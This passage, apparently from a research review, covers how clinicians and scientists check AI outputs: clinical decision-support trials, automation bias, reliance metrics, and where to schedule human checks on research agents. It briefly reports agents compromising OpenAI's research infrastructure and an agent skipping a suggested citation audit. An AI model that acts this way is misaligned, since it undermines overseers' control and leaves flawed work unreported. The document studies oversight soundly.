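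The raters saw only the written records, and officers with AI Consult wrote longer notes, so some of the gain may reflect better documentation of the same care. Pairs of physicians who rated the same record reached only fair agreement on whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, but the difference was not significant.

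Penda's active rollout relied on the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last response on any part of the record was red. The software also ran invisibly for officers without access, for comparison. At first both groups left 35–40% of visits in red, so the warnings were changing little. Penda then appointed experienced colleagues as coaches, discussed real cases in training sessions, and showed each officer how their rate compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among officers with access and stayed at about 40% among those without.

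The rollout may not explain all of the improvement between the induction and main periods. Penda fixed slow responses and adjusted the prompts during induction, so officers in the main period had a better tool as well as more encouragement. The confidence intervals for the two periods also overlap.

Officers may also have learned from the warnings. In the AI group, the share of visits where the model's first response to at least one part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35%. The share stayed between 45% and 50% among officers who couldn't see the warnings.

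### A randomized trial of patient outcomes

A later trial at Penda tested whether patients did better. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomized 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, judged by experts.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because the clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group. Neither result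 establishes an effect, and the researchers estimate that the tool's true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) leads with a different finding. Experts rated 2,000 records and found that officers with AI Consult were more likely to have recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. This agrees with the earlier study, but it is a secondary outcome, and the better records did not lead to a measurable difference in how patients fared over two weeks.

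One reason could be that officers often didn't do what the warnings recommended. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the officer's decision was unjustified in 71.6% of cases, so it must have objected to many partial responses as well as outright refusals.

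Unlike the earlier rollout, the trial added no incentives to use the tool, so it tested the alerts under routine conditions and doesn't show what they could achieve with sustained coaching. Treatment failure was also rarer than the researchers had expected, which made a modest benefit hard to detect. They calculate that a trial measuring rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions might need more than 100,000 patients.

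### Errors that survive sign-off

Reviewers are more likely to find an error when something on the screen contradicts it. In one g-AMIE case, the note omitted the patient's upper right abdominal pain and then rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A physician who read only the note would find the reasoning consistent, but the transcript beside it included the missing symptom. Vedadi and colleagues found that reviewers consistently corrected false details of this kind but rarely improved g-AMIE's diagnoses, which they couldn't check by comparing two texts.

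Many hospitals now use models to draft replies to messages patients send through an online portal. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts. In live pilots, clinicians used few drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. The drafts were longer than clinicians' own replies and did not consistently save time, though many clinicians felt their workload was lighter.

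Frequent editing shows that clinicians did more than click "send", but not that they caught the errors. Many of these studies measured edit distance, the amount of text that changed between the draft and the sent message. A clinician who rewrites the greeting but leaves a wrong dose scores higher on this measure than one who corrects a single digit. As with agreement rates, finding out how many errors remained would require an independent check of the answers.

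The quality of a draft's writing is a poor guide to whether it needs correction. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which health professionals compared ten GPT-3.5 replies with ten written by doctors. The health professionals rated the model's replies as more readable and more empathetic, but not significantly more accurate.

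Some errors can't be found by reading the draft alone. In another study in that review, Tse and colleagues had GPT-4 answer messages from the portal accounts of patients aged 12 to 17. Parents sometimes write from these accounts, and the model recognised them only 76% of the time. A reply meant for the teenager could then give a parent confidential information, even if every medical statement in it was correct. Such disclosures occurred in fewer than 1% of cases, but to catch them a reviewer would have to check who wrote the message.

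Errors can also remain because the model raises no warning. Korom and colleagues found treatment errors in 33.6% of the visits where AI Consult's last response on treatment was green. The rate was 68.1% where it was red, so the colours were informative, but green did not reliably mean that the treatment was free of errors.

Clinicians can also miss a correct warning. During the 2025 rollout, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which AI Consult produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. The alerts were not reliably visible at that stage, and Korom and colleagues could not determine whether the clinician saw them.

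### Sign-off withdrawn in steps

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot with the company Doctronic, whose AI agent renews prescriptions for patients who ask. Physicians check everything the agent does at first and less later. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the agent covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, and physicians review its output for the first 250 patients. The state has agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company follows the contract.

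TechTarget reports that the agent can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug. It may not start a new prescription, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. It also defers on some requests, escalating them to a physician instead of recommending renewal.

Results from the first five months came out in May 2026. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. At these rates, they disagreed with about six renewals per 100 requests, which the agent would have issued if nobody had checked.

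Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review. The pilot was still in its first phase, with a physician reviewing every recommendation, so the results provide little evidence of how the agent would perform unsupervised. The physicians' agreement with the agent is also a weak measure of its accuracy if they could see its recommendation before deciding.

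The number of cases reviewed limits what the first phase can establish. If physicians checked 250 renewals and found no dangerous error, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or 120 in every 10,000. Later spot checks would measure the error rate but catch few individual errors. If 50 of 10,000 renewals were wrong and physicians checked a random 5%, they would find two or three of the errors on average, and the rest would already have taken effect.

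In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended immediately suspending the programme. It objected that the state had not consulted it and warned that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The state's AI office replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation. That reply addresses the risk of wrong renewals but only partly the risk of outdated treatment, because a renewal can match the existing prescription when the patient needs a different drug.

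Neither the agent renewing a prescription nor the physician checking its work can consider a relevant test result that is missing from the patient's file. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines whether renewals should require access to the patient's existing health record, and compares this with the information clinicians normally have when they renew prescriptions.

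### Clinician time, overlooked errors and alert fatigue

| Arrangement | Clinician's time | What happens to an overlooked error |
|---|---|---|
| Draft for later approval (g-AMIE) | About 60% of a full text consultation, using a figure from an earlier study | It reaches the patient as a physician's advice |
| Live supervision (AMIE in Boston) | One physician for the whole chat, then the usual appointment | The patient reads it at once, but sees a clinician within days |
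| Alerts (AI Consult) | A median of 16.4 minutes per visit instead of 13.0 in the first study, and about 11 minutes in both groups in the trial | The clinician's own error stands, as it would have without the tool |
| Sign-off withdrawn in steps (Utah) | A review of every recommendation at first, and fewer later | Once prior review ends, the renewal takes effect |

Drafting can save the most time, because the model does work the clinician would otherwise do. It also makes the clinician's attention more important, since an unread draft can introduce an error the clinician would never have made. Alerts usually make visits longer. In the first Penda study, the extra time came mainly in visits where the software ran many checks, which suggests that officers spent it responding to the software's feedback.

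Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore warnings after seeing too many of them, especially unhelpful ones. This makes the threshold for a warning hard to choose. Suppose 10 of 100 visits contain a dangerous error. A strict threshold produces 12 alerts and flags 8 of the errors, while a loose one produces 50 alerts and flags all 10. If clinicians act on 80% of alerts under the strict threshold but only 40% under the loose one, they correct about six errors with the strict threshold and four with the loose one.

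Penda ran into this problem during testing. The first prompts produced red alerts whenever the patient's history was incomplete. Avoiding them would have required much longer notes than the clinics normally kept, so Penda relaxed that rule. It kept red alerts for missing vital signs because officers need them to choose tests and reach a diagnosis. A software fault added to the alerts, because acknowledging one triggered a new check of whatever the officer was still typing, and the unfinished text produced another.

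The first version of the tool showed nothing when the model had no concerns, and officers waited in case a warning was coming. Penda added the green checkmark to show them they could move on. Even after these changes, some officers complained about repeated prompts and about advice that kept changing during a visit. The officers who left the most visits in red got worse again towards the end of the study, and Korom and colleagues suspect they had disengaged from the tool.

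Reviewing drafts can tire clinicians as alerts do, even without the interruptions. g-AMIE's reviewers said reading and editing the notes took considerable effort. A physician who approves drafts has to make that effort for every patient, including the many whose drafts need no correction.

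## Why reviewers accept wrong outputs, and what helps

Most checks of an accurate model find nothing wrong, so a busy reviewer has little reason to keep checking closely. This helps explain automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions too readily. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which drew on aviation, medicine and the military and traced the problem to people's limited attention. They may give less of it to a task that a machine seems to be handling.

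According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), automation bias can lead people to overlook problems that a system doesn't flag or to follow its wrong advice. A clinical officer using AI Consult could miss a treatment error because the screen showed green, or make one because the software recommended the wrong drug.

The same report also describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they viewed AI more favourably. Software that lets a doctor accept a draft with one click but requires a written reason for rejecting it could discourage corrections in the same way.

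Evidence that time pressure leads reviewers to accept wrong outputs is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, concludes that the effect of time pressure may depend on the task. The paper also cites older research by Lee and Moray, who found that people are more likely to follow a system when they trust it more than their own judgment.

The opposite mistake is to reject a correct output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, links this mistake to people's confidence in deciding alone and to a belief that the system's advice is inferior. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment made a milder version of it by giving the AI's predictions too little weight. A remedy that makes reviewers more sceptical may lead them to accept fewer wrong outputs but reject more correct ones, so a study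 has to measure both.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

Schemmer and colleagues proposed a suitable pair of rates in 2023. The reviewer answers each case before seeing the model's advice and may then change the answer.

- The adoption rate (relative AI reliance, or RAIR) covers cases with a wrong first answer and right advice. It is the share of these in which the reviewer switches to the advice.
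- The resistance rate (relative self-reliance, or RSR) covers cases with a right first answer and wrong advice. It is the share of these in which the reviewer keeps the first answer.

Suppose two reviewers each judge 100 yes-or-no cases. The numbers are invented, and both reviewers start with the same first answers.

| First answer | Model's advice | Cases | Right in the end, reviewer A | Right in the end, reviewer B |
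|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| All | | 100 | 84 | 76 |

Reviewer A has an adoption rate of 75% (12 of 16) and a resistance rate of 80% (8 of 10). Reviewer B's rates are 50% and 40%. Each reviewer alone would get 74 cases right, and the model alone would get 80. At these rates, A working with the model does better than either would alone (complementarity), while B working with the model does worse than the model alone.

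Simpler measures don't distinguish these reviewers. They have the same agreement rate, since both end with the model's answer in 88 cases, and the same switch rate, since both switch to the model's answer in 14 of the 26 cases where they first disagreed with it. But 12 of A's switches correct an error, compared with 8 of B's.

The adoption and resistance rates leave out the 64 cases in which the reviewer and the model were both right from the start. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), which gives formulas for all these measures, points out that such cases aren't clear evidence of reliance. A reviewer who never read the advice would get them right too. Ten of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed judge reliance by final answers alone, a method that would count all 64 as appropriate reliance.

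Recording a reviewer's first answer also helps explain why reviewers accept errors. Reviewer A corrected only 8 of the model's 20 errors. In 10 of the remaining 12 cases, A had made the same mistake before seeing the advice, so being more suspicious of the model would probably not have helped. A gave up a right answer in only the other two. Neither rate counts the 10 shared errors, so researchers need to report final accuracy as well.

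In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions with and without a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with its help. They accepted right advice they needed 64.3% of the time (the adoption rate; 95% confidence interval 56.9 to 71.4) and kept a right answer despite wrong advice 64.6% of the time (the resistance rate; 51.0 to 78.4). The improvement in accuracy alone would not have shown that they failed to do each about a third of the time.

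These rates may not apply in a clinic that shows the advice immediately, because people who commit to an answer first may follow advice less, as Fogliato and colleagues found. Another limitation is that 20 of the 22 experiments used people without relevant expertise and 7 used a simulated AI, according to Raees and Papangelis.

Trust questionnaires can't replace these rates. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they were more willing to rely on the AI followed its advice more often, but the correlation was moderate (r = 0.425), so questionnaire scores explained about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. Even a questionnaire that predicted this perfectly couldn't distinguish reviewers A and B, who follow the same amount of advice.

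### Accuracy when the suggestion is wrong

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. They assigned each one a BI-RADS category, a standard grade that helps doctors decide what to do next. They also saw a category that supposedly came from an AI system. These suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms but wrong for 12 of the next 40. The group sizes in the table come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

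| Radiologists | Number | Correct category after a right suggestion | Correct category after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience only partly protected radiologists from accepting wrong suggestions. The inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that placed a mammogram in too high a category, a mistake that could lead to unnecessary tests.

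The gap between the last two columns may overstate the harm done by wrong suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues compared wrong suggestions with right ones, not with unaided reading, and right suggestions may have raised the radiologists' accuracy. The run of 10 correct suggestions may also have encouraged them to rely on the software. The figure for the very experienced radiologists is uncertain because there were only five of them.

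More experienced trainees did better in a study that used written findings instead of images. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast imaging cases. Each case came with an AI estimate of cancer risk, and residents saw either a correct or an incorrect estimate at random.

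The 10 residents in their first three years chose the right management in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. In malignant cases, where such errors could delay a cancer diagnosis, the figures were 92% and 48%. The 10 advanced residents, who had all completed a breast imaging rotation, scored 90.7% and 89.3%. They may have found the wrong estimates easier to resist than they would in practice, because the written reports already described the findings that a radiologist has to spot in an image.

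Doctors who choose to consult a chatbot can also adopt its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial published in NEJM AI, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output. The researchers offered half of them ChatGPT-4o's unmodified recommendations and the other half recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Both groups could ignore the advice and use ordinary reference sources.

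Three physicians who didn't know which group each answer came from scored the answers for diagnoses, supporting and opposing evidence, and next steps. Scores averaged 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with advice that included errors, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

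The trial measured how much worse physicians did with flawed advice than with correct advice. It can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. Some summaries misstate the result by calling the comparison group unassisted.

The 14-point average difference may also understate the effect of an individual error. *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the trial's registration, describes a comparison across cases, and three of the six cases came with correct advice in both groups. If the groups did equally well on those three, the difference on the cases with planted errors was about 28 points.

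*Augmentation or erosion?* grades the evidence that reliance on AI harms performance as a "signal", its label for findings from single studies or designs open to confounding. That label seems fair for the size of the effect in ordinary practice. But the direction of the effect is less doubtful, because several experiments with different specialists and software found that wrong suggestions lower accuracy.

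### Explanations

If reviewers can see why a model gave its answer, they might notice when its reasoning is faulty. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing failure.

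They diagnosed two written cases without AI, with 73.0% accuracy. They then saw six cases with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. About half the participants also saw image-based explanations of the predictions. The table gives the change from unaided accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
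|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Unlike the trials by Dratsch and Qazi and their colleagues, this experiment also measured how clinicians performed without AI, so it shows that biased predictions made them worse than they were alone. Explanations recovered 2.3 points of the loss, a difference that was not statistically significant (−2.7 to 7.2). They may help a little, but even a 7.2-point gain would leave much of the loss.

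The loss from biased predictions was also about four times the gain from standard ones. On these estimates, a hospital that showed predictions without explanations would see no net benefit if about one case in five received a biased prediction.

Written explanations can also mislead reviewers, because a language model can argue convincingly for a wrong answer. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they saw, although the explanations contained nontrivial errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the system presented its advice. But they did not significantly change how often participants overrode wrong advice (40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them).

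Older experiments found the same pattern. *Explain To Decide* (2023) reports that, in Schemmer and colleagues' study, explanations affected the adoption rate but had no significant effect on the resistance rate. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised the adoption rate compared with explanations based on features of the case, but lowered the resistance rate compared with no explanation.

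Citations were particularly strongly associated with both rates among the 46 physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. The adoption rate was 77% when the model's advice included a citation and 34% when it didn't, while the resistance rate was 35% with a citation and 92% without one. The researchers grouped the answers by whether they had citations, so the two sets of questions may also have differed in other ways.

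If the citations did cause these changes, they would add 43 right answers for every 100 cases in which a mistaken physician received right advice, and remove 57 for every 100 cases in which a correct physician received wrong advice. Citations would therefore improve accuracy only if the first kind of case outnumbered the second by at least four to three. An explanation that simply makes advice more persuasive can raise or lower accuracy, depending on how good the model is.

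### Forced reflection

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick acceptance of advice, for example by making people decide before they see the advice or by making them wait for it. Buçinca and colleagues, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), found that such steps significantly reduced reliance on wrong AI advice compared with simply showing people the AI's recommendation and an explanation.

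People with a high "need for cognition", who enjoy effortful thinking, benefited most from these designs, so the designs may do less for reviewers who already tend to accept whatever appears on the screen. Buçinca and colleagues also found that people tended to like and trust a design less when it helped them perform better. A hospital that chooses software by asking staff which version they prefer could therefore reject the one that helps them most.

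In a later review, Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing, second opinions and greater cognitive effort among the interventions that improved appropriate reliance, although results across all the interventions reviewed were mixed. They also describe evidence that people put in more effort when a mistake would matter more. For example, people depend less on an AI when an unprofessional email might reach their boss than when they are judging the mood of a tweet. Cognitive forcing may therefore work best if designers reserve it for consequential decisions.

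Reducing overreliance doesn't always improve the final result. Suppose a forced step raises reviewer B's resistance rate from 40% to 70% but lowers the adoption rate from 50% to 30%. In the 100 cases, B would keep three more correct first answers but miss about three more useful corrections, so accuracy would barely change. Answering first had a similar effect on both rates among the veterinary radiologists studied by Fogliato and colleagues.

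Penda's officers had to click to acknowledge a red alert, but they could do so without thinking about it. Asking reviewers for a diagnosis, or for one finding that contradicts the model's answer, at least requires them to look at the case.

### Training

The 44 physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had all taken an AI course and still followed planted errors. The course may have made them more careful, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show whether it did.

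*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* has the same limitation. This randomized trial ran in Pakistan from December 2024 to May 2025 and trained all 60 participating physicians to use language models. They then diagnosed up to six written cases. One group could use a model alongside conventional resources, and the other had conventional resources only. Among the 58 who finished, scores averaged 71.4% with access to a model and 42.6% without, an adjusted difference of 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2).

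The paper concludes that the result shows a critical need for AI education. But both groups had the training, so the difference between them measures the benefit of access to the model. Testing the training would require giving trained and untrained physicians the same model and including some wrong advice.

This result is hard to compare with Goh and colleagues' trial, in which doctors without such training gained almost nothing from GPT-4. Those doctors scored 74% with conventional resources, so they had much less room to improve than the physicians in Pakistan. The model alone also scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians in Pakistan did with its help, so they did not get everything they could from it.

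There is somewhat more evidence that clinical training protects against accepting wrong outputs. The advanced residents in Dusunceli Atman and colleagues' study were much less likely than the early-stage ones to follow wrong estimates, and Dratsch and colleagues' very experienced radiologists were misled less often than their juniors. Neither study assigned people to extra training, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But a protective effect is plausible, because someone who can solve the case without the model has a better chance of noticing that it is wrong. Clinicians may lose this skill if they leave most of the work to the model, which would weaken the protection over time.

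### Accuracy cues

Software can flag which outputs deserve more suspicion instead of relying on reviewers to be careful with everything. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomized trial with 72 physicians who had training in AI, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

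The treatment group saw two cues. One reported ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, to give the physicians a realistic idea of how reliable it generally was. The other rated its recommendation for each case with a number and a traffic-light colour. The software produced this rating by averaging the ratings of three language models from different families. The control group saw the recommendations without either cue.

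Qazi and colleagues found that the physicians with cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is direct evidence that a cue can help when a model makes mistakes, although the true benefit could be small. The treatment group got both cues, so the trial can't show which one mattered. The case-specific rating is the more plausible cause, because the benchmark figure alone can't help a physician tell a right recommendation from a wrong one.

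The published abstract gives no separate result for cases in which the rating was misleading. This matters because the errors in the trial came from the researchers. The three rating models probably wouldn't have made those errors themselves, which made the errors easier for them to spot. When ChatGPT itself makes a mistake, perhaps because a case looks like a more common disease, the other models may make the same mistake and give the wrong answer a good rating.

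In an invented example, reviewers without a cue reject 45 of 100 wrong outputs. When a cue marks outputs red or green, they reject 80% of the wrong outputs marked red and 20% of those marked green.

| Wrong outputs marked red, of 100 | Wrong outputs rejected with the cue | Change from no cue |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 68 | +23 |
| 40 | 44 | −1 |
| 20 | 32 | −13 |

The cue helps a lot if it detects most of the errors. If it detects 40 of the 100, reviewers catch about as many as they would without it, because the false reassurance on the other 60 cancels out the benefit. If it detects only 20, reviewers catch fewer than they would without it, even though every red light in this example marks a real error. Red lights on correct outputs would do further harm by leading reviewers to reject good advice.

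The closest evidence on false reassurance is that reviewers resisted wrong advice 35% of the time when it came with a supporting citation. A citation can reassure a reader in much the same way as an accuracy rating. AI Consult's green marks carry a similar risk because many of the visits they covered still contained treatment errors.

A hospital could test a cue by pairing some wrong outputs with good ratings and some right outputs with bad ones, then measuring the adoption and resistance rates for each combination. It should use errors the main model made naturally, because planted ones may be too easy for the rating models to detect. Ratings based on the model's stated uncertainty also need testing. Dratsch suggested displaying an AI's confidence as a safeguard, according to RSNA, but Raees and Papangelis list uncertainty displays among the interventions that had no effect on appropriate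 reliance.

### What raises and lowers trust

Trust in the model would help reviewers if it were higher when the model was right than when it was wrong. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues asked their residents to rate their confidence in each AI risk estimate from 1 to 5. The median rating was 4 for correct estimates and 2 for wrong ones, so trust followed accuracy overall.

| | Median confidence in right estimates | Median confidence in wrong estimates |
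|---|---|---|
| Advanced residents | 5 | 1 |
| Early-stage residents | 4 | 3 |

The difference was much smaller among the early-stage residents, who were also the ones the wrong estimates misled. Residents had to judge an estimate against their own understanding of the case, which only works if that understanding is good. The same process can mislead experts. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues warn that senior clinicians may dismiss a correct alert because it conflicts with an opinion they already hold. Raees and Papangelis note that people may trust a system highly because it agrees with them.

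Other influences on trust have little to do with whether an answer is right. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* notes that fluent explanations make a language model's advice seem more credible, and a model can write fluently about a wrong diagnosis. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants who made more use of the AI's explanations said they were more willing to rely on it, while those who made more use of the underlying evidence said they were less willing. The study measured correlations, so reading the evidence may have made people more cautious, or cautious people may have read it more.

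Familiarity can also change how people behave without improving their judgement, so the falling rejection rate in Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' study is hard to interpret. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have rarely studied how reliance develops over time.

Direct evidence about scientists is scarcer still. The domains Raees and Papangelis identify in their 22 experiments are mainly education, business and leisure, and nearly all the participants were novices. If scientists' trust works like that of the radiology residents, it should match a model's accuracy most closely within their own speciality. A chemist might quickly lose confidence in an AI agent that proposes an impossible reaction, yet trust a faulty statistical analysis in the same report.

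## Where to place human checks in long research tasks

A scientist who receives a finished report from an AI agent has to judge many decisions at once, including some outside their speciality. Checking the work along the way lets them stop a mistake before the agent builds on it. But every check takes time, and a scientist who has to approve every step may save little time by using the agent.

### From question to manuscript

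In *Dr. Claw*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents several open-ended medical research tasks, including a publication-quality study on classifying melanomas in Derm7pt, a set of skin images. An agent doing this study would pass through at least five points where a person could check its work. The errors in the table are invented.

| Possible checkpoint | What the agent has produced | A possible error | What to redo if nobody notices until the end |
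|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | A question and an expected answer | Earlier papers have already settled the question | Everything |
| Protocol | A plan for the data, comparisons and statistics | Images of one mole are in both the training and the test data | The data split and all later work |
| Code | Programs that load the data and train the models | Two labels are the wrong way round | The code, results and claims |
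| First results | Scores from a small trial run | A score is too good to be true | The full runs and the claims |
| Claims | A draft manuscript | The draft calls the model ready for clinics | The text |

Early errors do the most damage if left in place, so it makes sense to check early. But some of them only become visible later. *Best Practices for Scientific AI Workflows*, by Britton, Cappello and colleagues, describes a power-grid project in which a bug in the data-loading code mislabelled the values that a model was supposed to predict. (The guide is a US Department of Energy draft, partly AI-written and still under review.) Checking the hypothesis and protocol would not have caught the bug, because the code did not exist yet.

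### What triggers a check

A fixed checkpoint stops the agent at a planned stage, whatever it has found, so the person knows when to be available and the stop doesn't depend on the agent's assessment of its own work. This only works if the software enforces the stop. Dr. Claw, the research workspace that Song and colleagues built, suggests checks to the agent but can't force it to run them. In one of three test tasks, the agent never ran the suggested audit of its references, and its manuscript lacked real citations to related work.

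An agent can also request a check when it is stuck or unsure, much as a diagnostic model defers a single case. *OmniScientist* (2025) describes a protocol that lets researchers join a run and correct its course when the system needs human judgment. Such requests use people's time efficiently if the agent recognises its own problems. In a demonstration, Song and colleagues gave an agent the wrong location for the Derm7pt data. The agent stopped and reported the error, and once it had the right location it finished the analysis without losing earlier files. This problem was easy to recognise because a missing file produces an error message, whereas swapped labels usually don't.

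The third trigger is an action that is costly or hard to undo, such as ordering chemicals, starting a long computation or submitting a paper. Zheng and colleagues suggest delegating routine, reversible actions broadly and requiring stronger authorization for costly or irreversible ones. Suppose an agent wants to order $5,000 of chemicals, the order has a 4% chance of being wrong, and a reviewer would catch half of such mistakes. Review then saves $100 on average, so it is worthwhile if it costs less than that. With the same odds, reviewing a $1 computation saves two cents on average.

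An approval rule also needs technical limits, or the agent may be able to act without asking. Dr. Claw blocks any action that isn't on the list permitted by the user's current settings. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the service where it ran training tasks and restored it with much tighter restrictions.

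Approval rules miss mistakes that involve no dangerous action. An agent that chooses the wrong statistical test hasn't spent money or deleted anything, so a person would find the mistake only at a fixed checkpoint or if the agent asked for help.

### A model for scheduling fixed checks

*Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (Luo and Ding, 2026) treats the placement of fixed checks as an optimisation problem. An agent produces work in *T* stages, such as the sections of a paper or the steps of a data analysis. A person can check it *K* times, where *K* is fixed in advance and smaller than *T*. The person knows what they want but can't write all of it down at the start, so the agent works from an incomplete description. At each check, the person reviews all the work so far and gives feedback, and the agent revises it and continues.

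The aim is to choose the stages s₁ < s₂ < … < s_K after which to check, so as to minimise

J(S) = E[ Σₜ (w̃ₜ − Zₜ)² ] + Σₖ c(sₖ)

*S* is the schedule of checks. Zₜ is what the person wanted from stage *t*, and w̃ₜ is what the finished work contains for that stage. The theory treats both as numbers, so their squared difference measures how far the agent's work is from what the person wanted. E is the expected value, and c(s) is the loss added by a check after stage *s*. The total loss is the remaining error in all *T* stages plus the loss added by all *K* checks.

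Luo and Ding make five assumptions:

- What the person wants from later stages doesn't depend on the drafts that the agent has produced since the last check.
- The expected error in a new draft depends only on its distance *r* from the last check, counted in stages. They write this error as ρ(r). The start of the task counts as a check.
- A check reduces the error in every stage since the previous check to a fixed fraction κ of its original size, where κ is between 0 and 1.
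- The error ρ(r) grows with *r*.
- The cost c(s) grows with *s*, because a later check means more work to read.

If checks took no time or effort, the stretches of work that end in a check should be as equal in length as possible, because doubling a stretch more than doubles the error that builds up in it. Suppose the error at each stage equals the number of stages since the last check. A four-stage stretch then accumulates 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 units of error before review, so two of them accumulate 20. Stretches of three and five stages accumulate 6 + 15 = 21.

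The order of the gaps matters because reviewers have more to read at later checks. If a schedule has a gap of four stages followed by a gap of three, each ending in a check, swapping them leaves the total error unchanged, because the schedule still has the same gap lengths. But the check between them now comes one stage earlier and no other check moves, so reviewers have less to read overall. The same swap improves any schedule in which a longer gap comes just before a shorter one, so in the best schedule each gap is at least as long as the one before it.

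This result, which Luo and Ding call the nonuniformity principle, covers only gaps that end in a check, not the unreviewed stretch after the last check. Errors in that stretch count in full, while errors in reviewed gaps shrink to the fraction κ, so swapping the last stretch with an earlier gap would change the total error.

If the cost of a check rises steeply enough with each stage, the best schedule puts the *K* checks after the first *K* stages, one after each.

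### An example with ten stages

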